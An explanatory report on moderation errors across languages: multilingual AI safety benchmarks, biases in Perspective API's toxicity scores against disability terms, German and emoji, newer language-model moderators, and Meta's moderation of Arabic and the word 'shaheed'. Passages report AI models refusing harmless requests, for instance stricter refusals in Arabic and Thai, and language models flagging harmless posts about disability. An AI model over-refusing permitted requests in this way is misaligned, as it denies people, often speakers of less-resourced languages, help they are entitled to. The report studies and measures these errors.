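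Other tests support parts of the claim. In MSafeTemp, Olmo-3.1-32B answered none of the direct requests in the original English but 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama-3.3-70B answered 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI safety bodies jointly tested two open models in ten languages, including Persian, Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results.

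Evidence on wrong refusals is scarcer. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reports a test in which Claude was stricter in Arabic and Thai than in English, giving fewer harmful answers but refusing more harmless requests. The paper also cites a test of filters that block any text a model rates as statistically unlikely, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. These filters blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali questions and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages. HaloGuard in Hindi is still the clearest case of both kinds of error rising together.

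### Separating the causes of a safety failure

Part of the disagreement arises because a single failure rate combines several causes. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated them with a method from educational testing, which estimates a student's ability and a question's difficulty at the same time. They sent 315 malicious prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations (models with particular settings), ten times each. Their formula for the chance of a safe response is

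P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

θ is the model's general robustness and δ is its adjustment for the language. The difficulty terms are β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English; γ, how much harder the language makes prompts in general; and τ, the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

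Of the 61 configurations, 22 failed most often in English, including all 16 from Grok and all 4 from DeepSeek. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few bad mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. In low-resource languages, the same prompt was more likely to get a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next.

That inconsistency suggests how a Dual Curse could arise. If a model can barely tell harmful requests from harmless ones in a language, its decisions become more random and it makes more errors of both kinds. If it understands the language but is stricter in it, wrong refusals rise and harmful answers fall, as with Claude in Arabic and Thai. Better training data in the language would help with the first problem, while the second may only need a different setting. Zhang and colleagues' results can't show which case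 applies because they tested only malicious prompts. Adding harmless versions of the same prompts would show this.

### Counting wrong refusals in benchmarks

Few current benchmarks could show whether AI models refuse harmless requests more often in some languages than in others. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 and found that only five systematically measured errors on harmless text. One of the five covers only English and another only Bengali. Some of the benchmarks with the most authentic text, which native speakers wrote or collected in Arabic, Bengali and 15 African languages, got the lowest score for measuring these errors. The scores are rough, since two reviewers gave the same score only 51% of the time on a sample.

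Mustafa and Wu propose that every safety benchmark report both wrong refusals and harmful answers for each language. Lucas and colleagues make a similar but more detailed proposal. They would test matched prompts in 20 to 25 languages with different amounts of training data, have fluent speakers check the results, and publish the gap between English and each other language, along with the worst gap. A request would count as harmless if a policy written by the affected community allows it. This proposal is sound even if their evidence for the Dual Curse is thin, because reporting both measures together would confirm or refute it.

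Such a benchmark also has to recognize refusals in each language. In the governments' joint exercise, answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Persian tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. An automated judge that looks for blunt English-style refusals could miss these indirect refusals and underestimate over-refusal. Vij and colleagues concluded that such judges still need human oversight.

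The human checking need not be expensive. Measuring a 5% refusal rate to within about two percentage points takes about 456 harmless prompts per language, or 11,400 for 25 languages. At two minutes per prompt, one reader per language would need 380 hours in total. Professional translators for another benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review were paid between 19 and 54 dollars an hour. At those rates, the checking would cost between about 7,000 and 21,000 dollars. A second reader per language would double the cost and show which labels people disagree about. Given how many of MSafeTemp's "harmless" labels the experts rejected, it would make sense to report refusals of the disputed prompts separately.

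## Perspective API and its scores for disability, German and emoji

Chatbot users can see when a request is refused, but someone who comments under a newspaper article may never learn that software rated the comment before anyone read it. For almost ten years that software was often Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. (An API lets one program send requests to another.) A website sent Perspective a comment and got back a number between 0 and 1 for how "toxic" it was. Google will switch the service off on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

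Perspective launched in 2017 and by 2021 was handling 500 million requests a day. The New York Times, Vox Media and the comment company OpenWeb built it into their comment sections. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other hate speech detectors, 50 to measure how people talk online, 61 to evaluate what language models write, and 29 to filter language models' training text. If Perspective wrongly flagged a group's ordinary writing during filtering, the new model learned less from that group, and a later test that also used Perspective was unlikely to reveal the loss.

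### From a score to a block

Jigsaw called a comment toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. Besides toxicity, Perspective scored insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. It had no information about who wrote a comment or to whom, and it processed only the first 501 characters.

Perspective scored comments, and each site chose a threshold and decided what happened to comments above it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangements. A site can show the score to a human moderator, or send a moderator only the comments that score close to the threshold. A blog with no staff can delete everything above the threshold, though Jigsaw advised against full automation.

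Jigsaw recommended a threshold of 0.7, but a comment that scores 0.7 is not necessarily 70% likely to be toxic. The likelihood depends on how common toxic comments are on a site, and Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that 70% of the comments scoring 0.7 in that collection were toxic. On a site where only 8% of comments are toxic, which is the share in a large public dataset from Jigsaw, about 17% of the comments scoring 0.7 would be toxic. Comments with higher scores would be toxic more often.

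### "I am a deaf person"

A simple way to test for bias is to change one phrase in a sentence and see how much the score changes. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020), in *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, did this with 56 English phrases that refer to disabled people. All six researchers worked at Google, which makes Perspective API.

| Who the sentence names | "I am ..." | "I will fight for ..." |
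|---|---|---|
| A person, or people | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| A tall person | 0.03 | Not given |
| Blind people | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Deaf people | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| People with mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |

None of these sentences reaches 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, which some researchers used, Perspective would have flagged both sentences about mental illness.

The larger test found smaller effects. Hutchinson and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit sentences that contained "he" or "she", replaced the pronoun with each phrase and measured the change in score. Phrases that disability organizations recommend, such as "a person with dyslexia", raised the score by 0.007 on average. Phrases they advise against, such as "a slow learner", raised it by 0.057. Mentions of some kinds of disability raised it more than others, even in recommended wording. An average rise of 0.007 would push very few comments over any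 threshold, so the errors probably fell mostly on short sentences like those in the table, which people often use to introduce themselves and which contain little other text for the model to score.

To explain the bias, Hutchinson and colleagues looked at public comments that Jigsaw had released for training classifiers. Annotators had labelled 21% of the 4,889 comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words such as "homeless", "guns" and "drugs" were also unusually common in comments about mental illness. A model trained on such text can learn to treat mentions of mental illness as a sign of toxicity, much as HaloGuard learned to treat Chinese characters as a sign of harm, and so flag people who are describing themselves.

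This is only part of the explanation. A model that had learned only the difference between 8% and 21% would raise "I am a person" from 0.08 to about 0.21, not 0.62. The data also provide little evidence about blindness or deafness, because every other type of disability had fewer than 100 comments. The model may have seen too few ordinary sentences about those disabilities. Nobody outside Google could check, because Jigsaw never fully documented Perspective's training data.

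### German scores

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective rated German as more toxic than other languages. They started with about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries. The median score was 0.075 for tweets from Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 0.023 for the rest. People in German-speaking countries might post ruder tweets, so a fair test had to compare the same content across languages.

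Nogara and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation, so it is unlikely that the translator was simply dropping swear words. Italian tweets translated into both German and English gave similar results. Even summaries of Wikipedia articles, which are seldom abusive, scored higher in German than in English.

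The size of the problem depends on the threshold. Most German tweets scored far below 0.7, so a gap of 0.085 would not get them removed at that threshold. But a simulation that removed every tweet above 0.7 removed about ten times as many in German as in English translation. Nogara and colleagues also report that the gap grew with the German score, with a correlation of 0.9. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a tweet with a high German score has more room to score lower in English.

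The cause is still unknown. More than 10% of German scores fell on a few exact values, while scores in other languages were spread smoothly. This looks like a technical fault in the model. Umlauts don't explain it, since German tweets without umlauts had the same clusters of scores and Swedish tweets had no clusters. Particular words don't explain it either, because a program built to predict the odd scores from a tweet's vocabulary did no better than chance. Negative associations in the training text fit the scores for mental illness, but there is no support for that explanation for German.

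The inflated German scores also affected research. One study of QAnon groups on Telegram, for example, used Perspective and concluded that German messages were more toxic than English ones. In Hindi, Perspective scored abuse too low. It gave one term of abuse 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A site with one threshold for all its languages would have been too strict with German text and would have let Hindi abuse through.

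### HatemojiCheck

Emoji can break when a filter deletes the invisible characters inside them, as in GitHub's text cleaning for AI agents. Even when emoji arrive intact, a classifier still has to interpret them. *HATEMOJI* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) presents HatemojiCheck, a test of 3,930 short English statements. Most come from templates that name women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people or Muslims. Small edits turn hateful statements into harmless ones, such as swapping a hostile emoji for a friendly one. Three trained annotators checked every label.

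Kirk and colleagues used Perspective's identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, Perspective caught 71% of the hateful statements and wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless ones.

| Statement | Hateful? | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "My new manager is [group]" with a hostile emoji | Yes | 73% |
| The same without an emoji | No | 65% |
| The same with a friendly emoji | No | 53% |
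| "My new manager is a cat-lover" with a hostile emoji | No | 0% |
| "[Group] are nothing but" followed by a heart | No | 75% |
| "I hate" followed by an emoji that stands for the group | Yes | 14% |

Perspective reacted mostly to the written name of the group. A hostile emoji raised the share of sentences flagged only from 65% to 73%, and when an emoji replaced the name, Perspective missed most of the hateful sentences. Error rates also differed between groups, and Kirk and colleagues single out disabled people and women as badly served. The test exaggerates everyday over-blocking because its sentences are short, artificial and designed to be tricky. A threshold of 0.7 would also have flagged fewer of them.

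Kirk and colleagues then tried to train a better classifier. Annotators wrote statements that fooled it, and for each one they made a near-copy with the opposite label. After one round, which added about 2,000 examples with emoji, the share of hateful statements it caught rose from 77% to 91%. But the share of harmless statements it wrongly flagged fell only from 20% to 18%, and it still flagged 55% of the plain "My new manager is [group]" sentences.

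### What Google's repairs achieved

Google knew early on that Perspective API reacted to group names. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in 2018 Jigsaw's own researchers reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The researchers balanced the training data by adding harmless text that contained the same words, and they reported less bias without a loss of overall quality. Jigsaw then held a public competition, inviting outsiders to build less biased classifiers using about 2 million comments from the Civil Comments platform.

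The repairs were incomplete, as later tests with disability phrases and emoji showed. The competition data were also used to train Detoxify, a free set of classifiers. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis* (2021) examined two of Detoxify's models and still found a negative bias in how they scored discussions of disability.

Perspective became less strict over time. In 2023, researchers rescored a well-known collection of text snippets with a newer version of the service. About 10,000 snippets changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. In 2024 tests, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues measured how often the service flagged harmless text and how often it missed toxic text on four balanced collections.

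| Collection | Harmless text wrongly flagged | Hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (longer reader comments) | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| ToxiGen (hatred without slurs, mostly machine-written) | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| SBIC (stereotypes and insinuation) | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| HateXplain (short posts) | 42.3% | 20.6% |

By then Perspective hardly ever flagged harmless statements in ToxiGen, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones. On HateXplain it still flagged two in five harmless posts. Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or listing the changes, so it is impossible to say how much of the change in scores came from the bias repairs.

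### The replacements

Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool. It offers customers no help with switching to another service, but points them to similar tools that Perspective inspired.

Detoxify is the closest substitute, but it uses Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, covers seven languages instead of 18, and carries a warning that it may score profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into 13 fixed categories, but like Perspective, it can change without notice. Guard models such as Llama Guard let the operator write the policy, which helps a site that wants to allow, say, disabled people's jokes about themselves. However, two sites using the same model may then block quite different things.

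Hartmann and colleagues think researchers should build and run their own replacement for Perspective, with numbered versions and separate error figures for each language. They have also saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After December, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective, so a test of newly coined disability terms, for example, will have no Perspective scores for comparison.

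### Disability in newer AI moderators

Many sites will probably turn to general language models, which can follow a written policy and take context into account. Tests so far suggest that these models make fewer of Perspective's errors about disability but also some new ones.

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues also tested a newer moderation service from Google's cloud business, which flagged up to 99% of ToxiGen's harmless statements about disabled people and about Jews. They measured how well each service ranked hateful text about disabled people above harmless text about them, where guessing scores 50%. On Civil Comments, Perspective scored 95%, Amazon's service 96% and Google's cloud service 45%. Most of the services, though, made the opposite mistake and missed hatred of disabled people.

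Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, collected 175 ableist comments (ones that demean disabled people) and 25 harmless ones. They had 130 disabled people rate the comments on a ten-point scale, and Perspective and four language models rated the same comments.

| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Toxicity of harmless comments | Ableism of harmless comments |
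|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Perspective | 3.34 | 1.90 | No such score |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 2.97 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 2.53 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 3.06 | 3.21 |

The language models came much closer than Perspective to disabled people's judgment of the ableist comments. The models did worst on polite insults. Disabled raters gave 9.67 to a remark that autism is a gift because it makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80.

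Claude and Llama rated the harmless comments as more ableist than disabled people did. One post explained that a common word for people with dwarfism is a slur that still hurts them. Disabled people rated its ableism at 1.33, Llama at 6.0 and Claude at 6.6. A moderator that acted on such ratings would remove a post for objecting to a slur. This differs from Perspective's best-known mistake, which was to penalize people for naming their disability, because the post was about prejudice. The test included only 25 harmless comments, some unrelated to disability, so it can show that this happens but not how often.

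*Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in four language models that judged text about autistic people. The models recognized the vocabulary but relied on keywords, while human annotators considered who was speaking and what harm a remark might do. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) reports better results when the task is to explain and correct. Disabled participants agreed with GPT-4o's annotations of ableist language as often as with those of trained annotators from the disability community, and they preferred the AI's. These annotations came with explanations and suggested alternatives, so a writer could ignore a bad annotation, which isn't possible when a filter deletes the post.

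The kind of error depends heavily on the model. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several models the same English texts, half of them harmless. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones, including a statement that public schools should not admit disabled children. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, OLMo and Gemma-2-9B switched from one kind of error to the other on some of the text collections.

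A site can reduce both kinds of error by having a person decide the cases where the model is least sure. Gemma's error rate fell from 17% to 8% when Hu set aside the half of the texts it was least confident about. But a person would have to read that half, which is more than most sites can manage. Hu gives no separate figures for text about disabled people, so even this recent test can't show whether such text is wrongly flagged disproportionately often. Running the 56 disability phrases from 2020 through current models would be an easy way to find out.

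### Scores and removed posts

These audits measured Perspective's scores and did not count deleted posts. The sites that used Perspective decided what to do with the scores. Suppose 500 of 10,000 harmless comments score above the threshold. A blog that automatically deletes comments above the threshold removes all 500. A newspaper that holds them for moderators, who approve nine in ten, rejects 50 and delays the other 450, perhaps until the discussion is over. An audit of the scores would give the same result for both sites.

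The ten-fold difference for German has the same limit, because the simulation assumed that a site deletes every comment scoring above 0.7. A human moderator who reads German would presumably notice that most of the flagged comments were harmless. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that scores can do harm even when no comments are deleted. A site may review high-scoring comments last, or ask writers to reconsider their wording before posting, which may insult a person who has just mentioned a mental illness.

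A site's own records, however, miss the people who give up. *Lost in Moderation* cites earlier research with disabled people who post online, which found that wrongful removals led some to censor themselves or leave. Still, only the sites could count the comments they held back and how many of those a moderator later released. The archive of 5.9 million scores can't supply these counts, because it covers research collections and doesn't record what any site did.

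## Meta's moderation of Arabic

Meta could count the posts and comments it removes, which nobody who audited Perspective could do for the websites that used its scores. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, writes their rules, runs the classifiers and manages the reviewers. But it has published little of its removal data for Arabic, one of the most common languages on its platforms. Outsiders know about its Arabic moderation mainly from leaked documents, a report that Meta commissioned, users' complaints, and a long argument over one word.

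### Classifiers, word lists and reviewers

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automated check. Rate limits stop accounts that post too quickly, as bots do. Matching software compares each post with material that Meta has already banned and usually removes near-identical copies. Classifiers check for violations that Meta has not seen before. They may leave a post up, show it to fewer people, remove it, or send it to a human reviewer. Reviewers first see posts that seem severe, likely to break a rule, or quick to spread.

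Both the software and the reviewers use word lists. Some reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organizations for their region. Instagram can also block a hashtag, as it briefly did with #AlAqsa during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021. Al-Aqsa is a mosque in Jerusalem and the third-holiest site in Islam. Dawn's *How Facebook's language gaps muzzle political speech* reports that the company apologized and said its algorithms had mistaken the mosque for the Al Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, an armed Palestinian group.

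A removal can also put a strike on the user's account. Enough strikes reduce the reach of the user's other posts or close the account, so a mistaken removal can affect posts that no filter would have flagged.

Meta tests a new classifier by running it without letting it act on posts, while reviewers check its decisions. This is sensible, but it works only if the reviewers understand the posts.

### One language, many dialects

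Arabic speakers share a formal written language, but on social media many people write as they talk, and the spoken dialects differ widely. In Moroccan Arabic, for example, the word عافية means "fire", while in most other dialects it means "health". A common Levantine way to thank someone, يعطيك العافية ("may God give you health"), can therefore sound like a curse to a Moroccan. A trained reviewer would probably catch this well-known example, but slang, insults and political jokes cause the same problem and are less widely known.

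Dialect differences can cause errors in both automated and human review. Meta told its Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, that a classifier called "General Language – Arabic" makes the first check under its rules on dangerous organizations. A single classifier for all of Arabic will probably do best on the dialects most common in its training examples. If it wrongly flags a post, a reviewer who speaks a different dialect from the writer may confirm the mistake.

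*Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, a 2021 article, describes an apparent case of over-blocking involving a writer named El Sokkari, who had criticized a conservative Muslim cleric in Egyptian Arabic. Facebook's algorithms flagged the post as promoting terrorism, and human reviewers agreed. An internal investigation later found that staff who reviewed a set of El Sokkari's posts had wrongly acted against them 90% of the time. Facebook restored the posts and said it was considering hiring reviewers with more varied language skills.

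### Internal figures from 2021

The investigation was among the internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, made public in 2021. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story, describes others. Most of the Arabic moderators were Moroccans who struggled with the language's 30-odd dialects, and some relied on Google Translate. According to one document, moderators flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. Israel Hayom (2021) quotes another document: "we were incorrectly enforcing counterterrorism content in Arabic".

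The 77% is probably the share of posts flagged as terrorist content that were harmless, or about three wrong flags for every correct one. It can't be a false positive rate, because Facebook would then have flagged most of the harmless posts in Arabic. If one Arabic post in 10,000 was terrorist content and Facebook caught 80% of those, a false positive rate of about 0.03% would produce the 77%.

The error was still serious for the people it affected, because Meta punishes this kind of violation severely. But the news reports leave out how many posts Facebook checked, from which countries, and when, so the figure is a poor measure of the problem's size, though it is good evidence that the company knew it had a problem in Arabic. The documents also describe hate speech and terrorist content that Facebook missed in other languages.

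### The BSR report of 2022

After the fighting in May 2021, the Oversight Board recommended an independent examination of Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine. Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that works on human rights. From September 2021 to April 2022, BSR interviewed Meta staff and people affected by moderation decisions, and analyzed Arabic and Hebrew cases from the region, including decisions by software and by reviewers.

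BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. This was partly because Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Arabic posts therefore received more automated moderation than Hebrew posts, without enough people to correct the mistakes.

According to The Intercept (2022), BSR found that Meta may not have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who understood the dialect. Meta also had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle the surge in posts. Some users received "false" strikes when their posts were wrongly removed, and those strikes made their other posts less visible. BSR did not find that Meta intended any bias. According to Meta's *Due Diligence on Israel and Palestine*, BSR also praised some of the company's response, including an operations center with native speakers of both languages.

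The report is the strongest evidence from this period because BSR could see internal data on both languages. Its main limitation is that nobody without that access can repeat the analysis. According to Lawfare, Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part. It said it would study the feasibility of six others, and it rejected a proposal to fund public research on how legal duties to fight terrorism should relate to platforms' own rules.

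### Takedowns collected from users

Human Rights Watch documented more than 1,050 cases in October and November 2023 in which Facebook or Instagram removed or suppressed posts by Palestinians and their supporters, and called the censorship systemic. The cases show that the problem went far beyond a few users, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because they came from complaints, not a sample of all removals. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta censors pro-Palestinian views on a global scale, report claims* (2023) notes that the posts came from more than 60 countries and were mostly in English, so they also reveal little about Arabic dialects. Meta's rules on dangerous organizations, rather than its poor handling of Arabic, may explain many of the cases.

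*Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) had ten Arab annotators judge each of 448 removed Arabic posts, both by Facebook's published rules and by their own opinion. The annotators' understanding of the rules clearly differed from how Facebook had applied them. Arab readers may be lenient toward posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict, as Israeli readers might be toward posts in Hebrew. Even so, users will find it hard to follow rules that they understand so differently from the company.

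*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024), a report from the American nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), examines how several platforms moderate the Arabic dialects of North Africa. An estimated 100 million people speak these dialects. According to Thakur's summary, *New CDT research report*, the platforms had too little training data in the dialects and their language teams lacked people from varied backgrounds, which made automated moderation less accurate. Some users disguised their wording because they feared political censorship. Others organized mass reporting because ordinary reports seemed to achieve nothing.

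Both habits make moderation worse for everyone, because disguised words give classifiers fewer examples of ordinary speech and groups can also use mass reporting against harmless posts they dislike. The study relies on what people told the researchers, so it explains how the damage happens but doesn't measure it. CDT repeated the approach for Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, and CDT (2025) groups Maghrebi Arabic with these as "low resource" languages. A platform can therefore have plenty of Arabic data but very little in the dialect a given user writes.

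### The word "shaheed"

The word shaheed (شهيد) is usually translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers use it much more widely than English speakers use that word. It can refer to a soldier, someone who died in an earthquake, or a terrorism victim. The New Zealand government used its plural for the people murdered in the Christchurch mosques. It is also a first name and a surname, and many other languages have borrowed it.

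Meta keeps a list of "designated" people and organizations, which includes terrorists, hate groups and criminals. For years it removed every post that called a designated person shaheed, without its usual exceptions for news reports, neutral discussion and condemnation. Meta said the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta draws partly on public US government lists but keeps its own list secret, so a writer could not always know whether the rule covered a particular person.

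Meta had reviewed the rule since 2020 without agreeing on a replacement. In its request to the Oversight Board, Meta (2023) asked for guidance, and it offered three options:

1. Keep the ban.
2. Allow the word when the post clearly falls under an exception, such as news reporting, and contains no praise or signal of violence.
3. Allow the word unless the post contains praise or a signal of violence.

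The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as "Shaheed"* (2024) recommended a version of the third option. Meta had proposed six signals of violence, and the Board reduced them to three: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to use or carry one, and a reference to an attack or other event on Meta's list. It rejected signals such as "military language" as too vague. It also wanted the exceptions to apply even when a signal was present, because a newspaper in Pakistan may well report a militant's death with a photo of him holding a rifle.

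| Post that calls a designated person "shaheed" | Old rule | Board's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A resident's complaint about a road named after the person | Remove | Keep |
| A government press release confirming the person's death | Remove | Keep |
| An activist's criticism of the person's execution by the state | Remove | Keep |
| A news report with a photo of the person holding a weapon | Remove | Keep if the intent to report is clear |
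| The same photo, posted without any explanation | Remove | Remove |
| A post that celebrates the person's attack as an achievement | Remove | Remove |

The outcome is less clear for another of the Board's examples, a photo of a protest where placards call a designated person shaheed, posted without a useful caption. The Board listed the photo's removal as a problem with the old rule. But Meta also bans "unclear or contextless references" to designated people, and the Board left that ban in place, so a reviewer might still remove the photo.

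The Board delayed its opinion after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 to see whether the word's use had changed. Researchers reviewed more than 12,000 public posts and found only two that supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a designated person or group. However, the review covered only posts that remained online, and Meta had presumably removed many of the worst. Meta told the Board that it had also seen no change in how people used the word.

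In May 2024 Meta said it would test the Board's rule on real posts from the countries where people use "shaheed" most. By July, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term "shaheed" (شهيد)* (2024), the company had concluded that the three signals caught the most harmful posts and promised to adopt the rule in full. It has since cited the opinion in *Expanding free expression*, a page about the effects of the Board's advice, so the narrower rule appears to be in force in 2026. In March 2026 Meta took a similar approach to the conspiracy movement QAnon and to Antifa, saying it would remove content about them when it appears with signs of a threat.

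The Board also asked Meta to publish how accurately its classifiers apply the rules on dangerous organizations in each language or region. Meta refused, saying it did not intend to collect and share those figures, so outsiders cannot check whether Arabic speakers lose fewer posts under the new rule.

### The case for strict enforcement

A minority of the Board wanted to keep the ban or choose the second option. Some pointed out that terrorist organizations use the word to glorify killers, and that such praise can help them recruit. Others thought the lack of good data on both kinds of error was a reason for caution. CyberWell's *Meta's Oversight Board Loosens Policy Regulating Glorification of Violence* also opposed the change. The Board found no research linking the word to an increase in violence, but it acknowledged individual cases in which a desire for martyrdom had led to violent acts.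 A missed post that helps persuade one person to carry out an attack does far more harm than the wrongful removal of a complaint about a road.

Meta also has legal reasons to be careful. Its *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists among the company's reporting duties the EU's regulation on terrorist content, which requires platforms to remove such content within an hour of an order from a national authority. As an American company, Meta is also subject to US sanctions and laws against supporting terrorist groups. BSR concluded that some of the over-enforcement in Arabic came from Meta's interpretation of its legal obligations, and some from error. Lawyers may well have reason to prefer removing more than the law requires, but Meta turned down BSR's proposal to pay for public research on how much more platforms should remove.

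A ban is also simple to apply. Reviewers have little time per post, and they will agree more often if they need to check only a name and a word. Meta warned that its second option would need much more human review and would probably cause more mistakes.

These are good arguments for strict rules about terrorist content, but weaker ones for this ban. Meta's other rules still remove threats, support for terrorist groups and praise of their attacks, so the only extra posts the ban removed were those in which the word was the sole evidence against the writer. Removing those posts would have been worthwhile only if enough were dangerous, but Meta tested a sample and decided that too few were.

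### Meta's changes to enforcement in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and use automated removal more selectively. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% by the second quarter.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) later gave worldwide figures for what Meta calls enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports more than 36.5 million wrongly flagged posts on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. Together, that is over half a million a day, although less than 0.1% of everything people posted.

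Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a steady error rate in the last quarter of 2025, except when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrong removals. By the end of June 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

The fall in mistakes does not seem to have let much more harmful content through. Meta's estimates of how often users see content that breaks its rules barely changed in most categories. Its estimate for violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to world events. However, according to Drecksler (2026), users in the EU reported almost 38% more terrorist content on Instagram in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year. Wars and news coverage could explain this increase as easily as weaker enforcement.

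Precision can also rise because a platform removes less. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, from the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science, cites a Danish analysis that found Meta cut moderation volume on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. If Meta mainly dropped doubtful removals, precision would improve even if its classifiers got no better.

None of these figures is for Arabic. If Arabic posts made up 5% of all removals, 40% of the Arabic removals could be mistakes and the overall precision could still be 91%.

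Precision also counts a removal as correct if it followed Meta's rules, even if the post was harmless. Under the old rule on shaheed, a reviewer who removed the complaint about the road was correct by this measure. Narrowing the rule would have kept the post up without improving precision.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to report on their moderation twice a year. They must describe their automated tools and give an indicator of accuracy and the number of reviewers for each official EU language. Users can appeal against decisions, and the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years.

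Meta's indicator is the share of automated removals that it later reversed. These are its figures for the first half of 2025. The reversal rates are for Facebook, but the reviewers work on both Facebook and Instagram.

| Language | Automated removals later reversed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| German | 18.5% | 635 |
| Italian | 23.1% | 343 |
| Estonian | 6.4% | 3 |
| Maltese | 24.7% | 1 |
| Irish | 6.3% | 0 |
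| Arabic | Not published | Not published |

Maltese has the highest reversal rate of the 24 languages, about a third higher than German. People post at all hours, but a single reviewer on a 40-hour week is at work for less than a quarter of them. Meta's median time for deciding an appeal, across both services, is 0.9 hours, so software or people who don't read Maltese presumably decide many Maltese appeals. Malta has fewer than a million Facebook users, compared with 32.9 million in Germany, and many Maltese people also post in English. Germany has about 19 reviewers per million users, so the gap in reviewers per user is much smaller than 635 to 1.

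A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret. Irish has no reviewers and one of the lowest rates. Facebook may make few mistakes in Irish, or few people may appeal when no reviewer can read the language. Meta calls the rate only a rough guide, since some errors are never reversed and some restored posts had not been removed in error.

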